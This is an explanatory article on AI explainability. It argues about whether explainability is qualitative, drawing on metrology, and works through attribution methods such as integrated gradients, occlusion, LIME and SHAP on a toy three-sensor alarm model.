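# Explainability as a Property of AI Systems: Why It Has No Single Measure and How It Is Evaluated

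## What explainability covers and why it is called qualitative

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is explainable if people can account for its behaviour in terms they understand. The term "explainability" is used mainly in machine learning, where engineers train a model on examples instead of writing out the rules a program follows. A model is a mathematical function with many internal numbers, which engineers adjust until it reproduces the examples. A deep neural network, a common kind of model, may turn a photograph into the output "pedestrian" through layers of arithmetic on millions of these numbers. Anyone with access can read the numbers, but they do not obviously show why the network gave that answer, so people call it a "black box". Engineers who put AI into aircraft, cars and medical devices list explainability among the properties of a trustworthy system, along with accuracy,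 robustness and security.

Unlike accuracy, which has well-known formulas, explainability has no formula that its users agree on, and some engineers conclude that it is qualitative by nature. Whether they are right depends on what people want from explanations and on what "qualitative" means, since the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

### Explanation, interpretability, transparency

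*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) broadly defines an explanation as any information that helps a user understand, and tell others, why a model shows a certain pattern of decisions and how it reaches individual decisions. The form tends to depend on the type of data. For an image, it is often a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions that mattered to the output. For a text, it may be a set of highlighted words, and for a table of attributes, a set of rules. Most explanations concern predictions, but some concern training and help a developer decide, for example, whether a model needs more labelled data. An explainer is the procedure that takes a model, and usually one input, and returns an explanation.

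Interpretability is how readily a person can follow a model's workings. A list of four if-then rules is easy to follow and a deep network is not, though an explainer may still produce a useful explanation of the network. Many authors do not distinguish interpretability from explainability. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain, or to present something in understandable terms, to a human, which is more or less what other authors mean by explainability. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka et al., 2024), a review, repeats that definition but makes interpretability one of several dimensions of explainability. *Fostering Trust and Quantifying Value of AI and ML* (2024) instead reserves "explainability" for the mechanisms by which a system operates and "interpretability"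 for what its outputs mean, given the system's purpose. In that paper, explainability rather than interpretability concerns the inner workings, so readers need to check each paper's definitions.

Transparency concerns access to information about what data the developers used, how they built the system, and what its limits are. A table of requirements in *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023), a systematic review, equates transparency with traceability, and explainability with decisions that users and developers can understand. It lists accountability separately, as the mechanisms that make someone responsible for outcomes. These properties can occur separately. A bank could publish every internal number of its loan model without helping applicants understand why they were refused. Conversely, some explainers only change a model's inputs and observe its outputs, so they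 work even when the owner keeps the model's internals secret.

### What people want explanations for

Designers usually want a system to be safe and nondiscriminatory as well as accurate. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that, unlike accuracy, such criteria often cannot be completely quantified. For example, nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Explanation is used as a fallback because if a system can lay out its reasoning, a person can check whether that reasoning meets the criteria that nobody could fully specify.

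Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude from this that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that its objective, constraints or tests leave out something that matters. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. A radar operator who is unsure where a missile is can quantify that uncertainty and use the figure in her calculations. An incomplete problem statement introduces an error of unknown size that no calculation based on that statement will reveal.

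They give five examples. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot say completely what would count as knowledge, so she asks for explanations that she can turn into it. A safety engineer cannot list every situation in which a complex system may fail. A lender's notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and even a lender who encodes protections for specific groups can miss a bias that no one anticipated; developers of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, found gender bias in them only after developing them. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control while ignoring whether patients will stick to the treatment, so its objective is only a proxy for the real one. Finally, two well-defined aims may compete, as privacy and prediction quality do. This last case fits the argument less well than the others, since each aim can be fully specified and the only unknown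 is how much of one to give up for the other.

These cases cover most of the reasons people want a model explained. They want to know why it fails, whether it treats people fairly, and what they can learn from it. Ras and colleagues add that professionals have to answer for their decisions, so a doctor who follows a network's recommendation needs to be able to justify doing so. Different needs call for different explanations. Somebody looking for systematic bias wants a global explanation, which describes the patterns in a model's behaviour as a whole, whereas a rejected loan applicant wants a local one, which describes a single decision. A clinician at the bedside also has to take in an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have hours. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose these differences as hypotheses to test by experiment, but the differences already make it doubtful that one explanation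 could serve everybody equally well.

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, a system needs no explanation if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust its decisions despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) describe a similar position for critical systems in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*. They discuss a US Federal Aviation Administration initiative that would certify a product if its intended functions are right, its implementation matches them, and any part of it beyond those functions does no unacceptable harm. They note that under this approach a machine-learning model could remain a black box if neither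 the safety assessment nor the component's specification requires explainability.

The incompleteness argument gives a reason to want explanations, but it does not show that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make the gaps visible. Another way is formal definition. Researchers on privacy and fairness have formalised some of their criteria and made progress on them without needing interpretability.

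Even if people turn to explanations for what they cannot quantify, researchers can still measure how well those explanations work. Similarly, nobody can list in advance every fault a bridge inspector might find, but someone can plant ten faults and count how many she finds. Among other evaluations with and without people, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend testing whether explanations help users identify more errors.

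### The claim of the Confiance.ai programme

In Confiance.ai, a research programme with French government funding, companies such as Thales and Valeo work with public laboratories on AI for safety-critical systems. One of the programme's aims is to find a way to assess trustworthiness. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) break trustworthiness into attributes and look for a metric for each, intending to combine the results later. They give several formulas for data quality. Completeness, for instance, is the share of data items that are not missing. For local robustness, they give a logical condition that the model's output must stay the same for every input within a distance δ of the original.

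Mattioli and colleagues (2023) call explainability one of the richest attributes of AI systems and one of the hardest to assess, because engineers expect several things of it. It should show why learning algorithms succeed or fail. It should also support accountability when a machine takes over a safety-critical task from people. For a self-driving vehicle, they say the basic requirement is to characterise what each branch of its network contributes to detecting a pedestrian or an obstacle. Finally, explainability should help make sense of apparent contradictions, such as a network misclassifying an input that is statistically indistinguishable from those it learned from. They write that the term encapsulates all these needs "and is therefore a qualitative attribute of AI-based systems", and add that no unified methods or scales exist for evaluating it.

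That passage contains an observation about a word, an inference, and a report on the state of the field. The observation is fair, and other authors support the report. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. Three years later, Ras and colleagues named the lack of a ground truth as a main obstacle, because in most cases no correct explanation is available to check a new one against. They also noted that the preferred metric depends on the purpose of the evaluation and on the users. The inference, marked by the word "therefore", is harder to accept, and how well it holds depends on what "qualitative" means.

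### Three meanings of "qualitative"

The programme has its own definition, in which Mattioli and colleagues (2023) call an attribute quantitative if its values are numbers that come from a measure or a comprehensive statistical overview, and qualitative if its assessment rests on detailed analysis and interpretation of a limited number of samples. This resembles the distinction in social science between large surveys and small sets of long interviews. An engineer who studies the heatmaps for a dozen missed pedestrians does qualitative work in this sense. But the description fits her procedure more than it fits explainability. If she computed a score over ten thousand images the next day, the attribute would become quantitative without any change in the system.

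Another meaning of "qualitative" comes from the theory of measurement scales. The standard source is the International Vocabulary of Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). Its first chapter, ISO's *Quantities and units*, defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as a number and a reference together, such as a rod's length of 5.34 metres. The reference is often a unit, which is itself a quantity that people adopt by convention so that they can express other quantities of the same kind as a ratio to it. Quantities are of the same kind if they are mutually comparable, as diameter and wavelength are because both are lengths. Energy and the moment of a force are by convention not of the same kind, even though they have the same physical dimension.

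Nominal properties, such as the colour of a paint sample or the two-letter code of a country, are at the other end and have no magnitude. Ordinal quantities, such as Rockwell hardness and the octane number of petrol, lie in between. Their values can be ranked, but the differences and ratios between them have no physical meaning, so a material with a Rockwell reading of 60 is not twice as hard as one with a reading of 30. An attribute would be qualitative in the scale sense if only a nominal or, at best, an ordinal scale were available for it.

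Mattioli and colleagues (2023) apply a strict version of metrology's definition of measurement, in which a physical property is compared with a reference quantity of the same kind. They conclude that trustworthiness cannot be "measured", although each attribute that contributes to it can be placed on some type of scale. Under that definition explainability could not be measured either, because there is no standard explanation to compare others with. The International Vocabulary of Metrology is more permissive and allows the reference to be a measurement procedure instead of a unit. JCGM's *VIM3 2.1 measurement*, the vocabulary's entry on the term, also includes counting, and an annotation to the entry admits models and calculations. The vocabulary's examples of ordinal quantities include a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. A user's rating of how clear an explanation is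 could qualify in the same way if evaluators agree on a procedure for collecting it, but such ratings could not show that one explanation is twice as clear as another.

Metrologists disagree about where the boundary lies. The 2021 draft of the vocabulary's next edition, published online by BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, counts ordinal properties as quantities and records the dispute in notes. A second draft by JCGM (2023) adds a chapter on nominal properties, which it says are "examined" rather than measured, and describes as controversial whether order alone makes a property quantitative. *The meaning of measurement in metrology*, a discussion article, proposes widening "measurement" to cover nominal scales, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who distinguished nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. As long as metrologists disagree about what counts as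 measurement, appealing to metrology will not by itself settle the status of explainability.

Explainability is also called qualitative because it depends on human judgement. Mattioli and colleagues (2023) contrast objective attributes with usability and interpretability, which they link to human judgement, and expect people to play a considerable part in judging the quality of explanations. In the programme's 2022 paper, they described human evaluation as the most reliable way to date of assessing explainability. They wrote that automatic metrics are more objective and easier to apply at scale, but are hard to establish and may depend on the application.

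An evaluation that depends on people can still produce numbers. In a forward simulation test, one of the experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, participants see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. A participant who gets 30 of 40 predictions right scores 0.75. This score is a ratio of two counts, and the vocabulary treats both counts and such ratios as quantities. It does not depend on her opinion of the explanation. In other cases too, only some of the meanings of "qualitative" apply. If a thousand nurses rate explanations from zero to five, the sample is large, but the scale is ordinal and the ratings rely heavily on judgement. A program that scores five heatmaps by formula has a tiny sample, but it uses a full numerical scale and no judge.

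### Whether a bundle of needs must be qualitative

Accuracy also has several measures, and people choose among them by purpose. Take a model that screens 1,000 scans, of which 10 show a tumour. A model that calls every scan healthy is 99% accurate but misses every tumour. A second model flags 40 scans, 9 of which show a tumour. Its accuracy is lower, at 96.8%, but its recall, the share of tumours found, is 90%, against zero for the first model. Its precision, the share of flagged scans that do show a tumour, is 22.5%. Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed tumour and a false alarm would each cause. Mattioli and colleagues (2023) write in the same paper that the choice of metric depends strongly on how the stakeholder defines the criticality of the application. Yet nobody infers from this that accuracy is a qualitative attribute.

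So the fact that explainability covers several needs is not enough to show that it is qualitative. In metrology, a quantity can have several components. A force has three, and ISO counts a vector as a quantity as long as its components are quantities.

A defender of the programme could reply that explainability is harder to measure than the comparison with accuracy suggests. Recall, precision and accuracy are all calculated from the same four counts: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The parts of explainability have no such shared data. Testing whether an explanation matches what the model computes requires experiments on the model, while testing whether a nurse can use it in ten seconds requires experiments with nurses. This difference partly explains why no unified method exists, but each part could still have its own number. To justify calling explainability "qualitative",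 one would have to show that some of the needs cannot be measured numerically at all, and the 2023 paper does not attempt this.

In a later review from the programme, published in 2024, Awadid and colleagues instead give formulas for two aspects of explainability, namely how closely an explanation tracks the model's outputs and how well it reflects the model's reasoning. They describe a sampling procedure for a third, how much an explanation shifts when the input changes slightly. They call only usefulness "qualitative" and propose assessing it by asking users, for example, whether an explanation would improve their performance. They say explainability has three dimensions but then list six, so the division is not settled.

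Some explainability metrics are also easy to compute but of limited use. *Fostering Trust and Quantifying Value of AI and ML* proposes as the key metric the number of explanations given, divided by the number of records that could have one. This is a valid ratio, but a system that attached the same empty sentence to every record would score a perfect 1. The ratio measures how often a system delivers an explanation, which may be useful for an audit, but not whether the explanation is correct or whether anyone understood it. Many such numbers exist for explainability, but its users do not agree on which need each one addresses.

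### Two readings of "decomposed"

Mattioli and colleagues (2023) call explainability qualitative, but they offer a way to make it tractable. Citing Ras and colleagues, they write that recent surveys suggest explainability "can be decomposed by the methods used to evaluate it". This may mean that explainability divides according to the techniques engineers use to examine a model, or according to the tests people use to judge an explanation.

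The list that follows in the 2023 paper supports the first reading, because all three families of methods in it produce explanations. Visualisation methods show which parts of an input influenced the output, distillation methods train a simpler model to imitate the original, and intrinsic methods build the explanation into the model's design. An engineer can use these methods to evaluate a network, for example by studying a heatmap, but they do not assess the quality of the explanation itself.

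The survey by Ras and colleagues sorts the methods that produce explanations into the same three families and covers the evaluation of explanations separately, with its own criteria and its own division between computed tests and tests with people. This separation matters in practice because a team that has installed one explainer from each family has covered the programme's list but has not yet evaluated any explanations. Both readings are worth following, starting with the explainers, because a procedure must produce an explanation before anyone can judge it.

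### A model with three features

Real networks are too large for working through an explainer by hand. A model with three input features is enough to show how explainers differ:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 · x₃

An obstacle alarm might use two cameras and a radar. Each camera reports a confidence score between 0 and 1 that there is an obstacle. The alarm takes the higher of the two scores and adds half of the radar's value. If the first camera reports 1, the second 0.9 and the radar 1, so that x = (1, 0.9, 1), the output is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

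A common way to explain such an output is an attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed. Many explainers need a baseline for this, a neutral value that replaces any feature they treat as absent. Here the natural baseline is 0, meaning that a sensor reports nothing, and the output is also 0 when all three features are 0. The radar's share of the 1.5 seems easy to determine because its term is separate from the rest. The cameras' shares are harder to determine because the first camera set the maximum, but the second was only 0.1 lower and would have produced almost as high an output without the first.

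## Heatmaps from gradients and from removed inputs

Visualization methods, the first family in the survey by Ras and colleagues, are one way to calculate such shares. In a photograph the features are pixels, and colouring each pixel by its attribution produces a heatmap. Most of these heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, made by a separate procedure after the model is finished. Backpropagation-based methods send a signal through the network from output to input. Perturbation-based methods change the input and record how the output changes.

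### The gradient

The gradient of a model at a given input is a list of slopes, one for each feature, that give the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes all the slopes in a single pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned them into heatmaps for an image classifier. They computed the slope of the network's score for one class with respect to every pixel, and coloured each pixel by the slope's absolute value. They reasoned from linear models, where the weight on a pixel shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image it behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient.

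For the obstacle alarm at (1, 0.9, 1), a slight rise in the first camera's score raises the maximum by the same amount, so its slope is 1. Moving the second camera from 0.9 to 0.91 changes nothing, because the first camera's score is still higher, so its slope is 0. The radar's slope is 0.5, so the gradient is (1, 0, 0.5). Image networks often also take maximums, in max-pooling layers that pass on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Simonyan and colleagues show that the gradient at such a layer goes entirely to the largest input. An input that is only slightly smaller therefore gets a gradient of zero, the same as a camera that is switched off.

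A slope also doesn't measure a feature's contribution, since the radar's slope would be 0.5 even if the radar reported nothing. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, make this objection with a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same for every image and so cannot show what mattered in a particular one. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value helps. For the alarm, this again gives (1, 0, 0.5), because the first camera and the radar both report 1, but if the radar reported nothing, it would now get 0.

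Multiplication does not help when the output has levelled off, or saturated. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient assigns no credit to x, even though x alone produced the rise. The same would happen to the alarm if its engineers capped the output at 1. The uncapped value at (1, 0.9, 1) is 1.5, so small changes in the sensors would not change the capped output, and the gradient would be (0, 0, 0) while the alarm was at full strength.

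### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat spot by collecting slopes along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, integrated gradients, assigns feature i the value

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, it is the feature's average slope along a straight line, multiplied by the distance the feature travels. A computer approximates the integral by taking the slopes at evenly spaced points and averaging them. The paper reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, although a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

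In the alarm, all three readings grow in proportion along this line. The first camera's reading stays above the second's, so the slopes are (1, 0, 0.5) everywhere and integrated gradients gives (1, 0, 0.5), the same as the plain gradient. The capped alarm reaches its limit of 1 at α = 2/3, so each slope keeps its usual value for the first two thirds of the line and is 0 after that. Integrated gradients therefore gives (0.67, 0, 0.33), whereas the plain gradient gave only zeros.

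In both cases the attributions add up to the change in output: 1.5 for the original alarm and 1 for the capped one. This property is called completeness, and its general form is

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness holds because adding up slopes along a path gives the total rise, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. It lets people read each attribution as a portion of the change in output, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. This matters most when people use the output as a number, as with an insurance premium. For one molecule in a drug-screening network, Sundararajan and colleagues could state that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. Completeness also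 gives engineers a simple check, because if the attributions do not add up to the change in output, the calculation needs more points along the path.

But completeness fixes only the total, and giving each camera 0.5 would also add up to 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a close relative of the alarm, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, the smaller value. Shapley values, which average over all the orders in which features can be switched on, would give each feature half. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. They do prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to symmetric features with equal values, where "symmetric" means that swapping the features never changes the output. The two cameras are symmetric, but if they report 1 and 0.9, the guarantee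 doesn't apply and one camera gets all the credit.

The attribution also depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier or a vector of zeros for a text model. An output near zero is not enough on its own. Someone could make tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, but if that picture were the baseline, traces of the changes would appear in the heatmap. Even a sensible baseline can determine how the inputs rank. Suppose that the second camera has a dirty lens and reports 0.5 on an empty road, so the engineers choose (0, 0.5, 0) as the baseline. Along the new line the second camera stays ahead until α = 5/6, and the attribution becomes (0.17, 0.33, 0.5). The second camera now gets twice as much as the first, for the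 same model and the same input. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula also gives zero attribution to any pixel that is black in the photograph, even if the network recognised the object by its black parts.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, divides up the output itself instead of measuring slopes. It starts with the output value as the "relevance" of the last unit. (A unit is one of the small calculations that make up a network.) Each unit k then hands its relevance Rₖ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

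Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the value of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to k. The total stays the same from layer to layer, all the way to the pixels.

In the alarm, the last step adds 1 from the maximum to 0.5 from the radar, so these are their relevances. An engineer could then pass the maximum's relevance entirely to the first camera, or split it between the two cameras in the ratio 1 to 0.9, which gives (0.53, 0.47, 0.5). Both versions conserve the total of 1.5. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this freedom. They define the method as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that relevance propagation can assign different attributions to two networks that give identical outputs for every input, and they construct such a pair. Integrated gradients assigns both networks the same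 attributions because it depends only on the function a network computes.

### Explaining a unit instead of a prediction

Activation maximization explains a unit of the network, whereas the gradient, integrated gradients and relevance propagation each explain the prediction for a single input. An engineer holds the trained weights fixed, picks a unit, and adjusts the input step by step in the direction of the gradient until the unit responds as strongly as possible. The result is a synthetic image of what the unit responds to. Simonyan and colleagues applied this procedure to the units that score classes, with a penalty on large pixel values. They maximized the raw score rather than the probability, because a class can also become more probable when the scores of other classes fall.

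With a small penalty, the procedure returns either (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1) for the alarm, depending on where it starts. Both correctly describe what sets off the alarm, but neither depends on the readings (1, 0.9, 1). Ras and colleagues therefore recommend activation maximization for checking whether a network has learned concepts that people recognise, not for explaining individual predictions.

### Occlusion

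Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that most attribution methods do not start from a definition of what makes a region important. They cite findings that some backpropagation heatmaps look the same regardless of which output unit they are meant to explain, or even of the network's weights. Perturbation has a clearer meaning from the start, because a region matters if changing it changes the output.

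The simplest version is occlusion, which replaces one feature or region with its baseline and records the drop in output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs to test whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network predicted "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and not the ball. The procedure runs the network once for each position, so a finer heatmap takes longer.

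For the alarm, replacing the first camera's 1 by 0 leaves max(0, 0.9) + 0.5 = 1.4, a drop of only 0.1. Removing the second camera changes nothing, and removing the radar lowers the output by 0.5. Occlusion therefore gives (0.1, 0, 0.5). The first camera scores so low because the second camera's 0.9 becomes the maximum when the first is removed. The three scores add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.9 of the original output of 1.5 unexplained. Removing both cameras together lowers the output by 1, although their separate drops add up to only 0.1. Ras and colleagues point out this weakness, noting that occlusion hides one region at a time and cannot handle features whose joint presence matters.

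Redundancy of this kind is common in photographs, where a network may recognise a dog by either ear, and engineers deliberately add it to safety-critical systems. Saturation adds to the problem. When the alarm's output is capped at 1, removing any single sensor leaves the uncapped value at 1 or more, so occlusion gives (0, 0, 0), as the gradient does.

### Learned masks

Instead of trying one square after another, Fong and Vedaldi let an optimisation procedure search for the region. A mask m assigns each pixel a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). In their "deletion game", the computer looks for the mask that minimises

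λ · ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m))

where the first term is the amount of image removed, multiplied by a penalty λ, and the second is the network's score for class c on the altered image. A "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. Since a mask can remove several regions together, it can detect features that back each other up.

The penalty is hard to set. If each sensor in the alarm can only be kept or removed, any λ below 0.5 makes it best to remove all three, and any λ above 0.5 makes it best to remove none, so no setting singles out the cameras. Fong and colleagues attribute the difficulty to adding terms that have no common unit, and they fix the size of the mask in advance instead. With exactly two sensors to remove, the best deletion is both cameras, which lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5. With exactly two to keep, the best choice is the first camera and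 the radar, which preserve the full 1.5. Only the deletion answer includes the second camera. Both answers are right, because that camera is unnecessary while the first one works but must also be removed to keep the alarm quiet.

Other people can check a mask because it edits the actual image. For a photograph that the network classified as "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask highlighted a spoon and not the jar of sauce. They blurred each by hand and found that the spoon affected the score more. This may be because pictures labelled "chocolate sauce" seemed to contain more spoons than jars, judging from some of the training images.

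Every perturbation method must replace the removed part of an image with something, and the result may resemble nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may then drop simply because the network was not trained on such images. Optimising the mask increases this risk because it searches for whatever lowers the score. Early masks by Fong and Vedaldi added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, or sharp artifacts in the sky beside a pole that they were supposed to delete. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by blurring regions instead of painting them a flat colour, forcing masks to be smooth, and shifting the image slightly at random so that a mask could not depend on exact pixels. These measures make strange inputs less likely, but a blurred patch in an otherwise sharp photograph is still unusual.

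### Use on current models

A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can have its own attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues computed such attributions for a translation system in 2017 and found, for instance, that the German "morgen" was attributed mostly to the English "morning". The same procedure works in principle for a chatbot, but a 300-token answer has 300 separate attributions, which somebody has to combine before a reader can use them.

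Many current models also take images and text together. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, write that only a few post-hoc methods extend to such models. They name relevance propagation and DL-Backtrace, which Sankarapu helped develop. They contrast these with Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients to weight the image patterns detected in a network's last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the image but cannot show what the text contributed. If a medical model reads a scan together with a written report, its Grad-CAM heatmap will highlight part of the scan even when the answer came mainly from the report. Seth and Sankarapu argue from the literature and do not test the methods, so their paper is better evidence of how few methods are available than of how well they work.

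Access to the model also limits the choice of method. Gradients and relevance propagation require the model's internal numbers, so if a company keeps these secret, its customers have to rely on perturbation.

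## Simpler models that imitate the original

Distillation, the second family in the survey by Ras and colleagues, explains a model by training a simpler one, called a surrogate, to imitate it. People then read the surrogate in place of the original. Occlusion runs the original on altered inputs and produces only one score per region, whereas a surrogate makes its own predictions, so anyone can check how often it agrees with the original.

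### LIME

A local surrogate only has to imitate the original near one input, so it can be very simple. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME divides the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. It makes thousands of copies with random parts missing, runs the original on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the input. Finally it fits a linear model to these results, and the coefficients are the explanation. Formally, it looks for the surrogate g that minimises

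L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy keeps. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and input grows, and the width σ determines how quickly. Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate that uses more than K parts, to keep the explanation short. They choose the K parts with the lasso, a regression method that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

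The sensors of the obstacle alarm, max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 · x₃, have only eight on-off combinations, so a linear model can be fitted to all of them without random sampling. The table gives the best linear fit at (1, 0.9, 1) for three neighbourhoods, which differ in the factor by which a combination's weight shrinks for each sensor that is off.

| Weight factor per missing sensor | First camera | Second camera | Radar | Constant | Surrogate's output with all sensors on |
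|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all combinations count equally) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 1.725 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Close to 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

LIME returns the occlusion scores in the narrowest neighbourhood, but in the widest it gives the second camera almost as high a score as the first. Each row is the best fit for its neighbourhood, and the method provides no way to tell which width is right. The two wider surrogates also do not reproduce the output of 1.5 that they should explain.

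LIME has to sample when inputs are larger, so two runs can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise because distant copies get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the surrogate introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. More samples reduce the noise but take longer. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network.

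A linear surrogate may also be the wrong kind of model. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, removing patches of a photograph will not reveal that reason. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing users that measurement. Even so, a short list of words can expose a bad model. One classifier distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

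Ras and colleagues point out that LIME does not show users how far from the input its coefficients still hold. Anchors, a later method by LIME's developers, returns an if-then rule instead. The rule names a few features that are enough to determine the prediction, whatever the values of the others. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever its output is at least 1. Then "if the first camera reports 1, the alarm sounds" is an anchor, because no reading from the other two sensors can prevent this. The rule has a clear scope, but it does not predict what happens when the camera reports 0.8.

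### Shapley values

LIME's developers chose its weighting by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead looked for conditions that leave only one possible attribution, and found it in the Shapley value. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley had proposed this value in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. In their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the features are the players. If F is the set of all features and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, feature i receives

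φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in output when feature i joins, over all possible orders.

In half of all orders, the first camera comes before the second, so it adds 1 and the second adds nothing. In the other half, the second camera adds 0.9 and the first adds the remaining 0.1. The cameras' Shapley values are the averages, 0.55 and 0.45, and the radar's is 0.5 because it always adds that amount. These values sum to 1.5, as integrated gradients do, but the second camera's integrated gradient was 0. Its Shapley value is higher because it also covers the case in which the second camera is on and the first is off. The 0.45 is more useful to an engineer who wants to know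 whether the alarm has a working backup, but the 0 better shows which camera set the current reading.

Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that consist of a constant plus one number for each feature present. They require three properties:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

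They prove that only Shapley values have all three. LIME with its usual weighting violates local accuracy in the first two rows of the table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the proof applies only once v is fixed, and v depends on what replaces an absent feature. With the dirty lens from the previous section, where the second camera reports 0.5 on an empty road, the Shapley values become (0.3, 0.2, 0.5).

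SHAP usually replaces absent features with values from the data, which causes problems when features depend on each other. Suppose a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal and are 1 half the time. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. If the explainer draws missing values independently, it credits all of the 0.5 to the first input. If it draws values consistent with the known ones, the first input can be inferred from the second, so each gets 0.25 even though the model never uses the second. Ras and colleagues call TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree models, unreliable for this reason. But drawing values independently means running the model on combinations that never occur, such as (1, 0) here, and its behaviour on those may be irrelevant. The choice of method depends on whether the explanation should describe the model's formula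 or what can be inferred about its output from the inputs.

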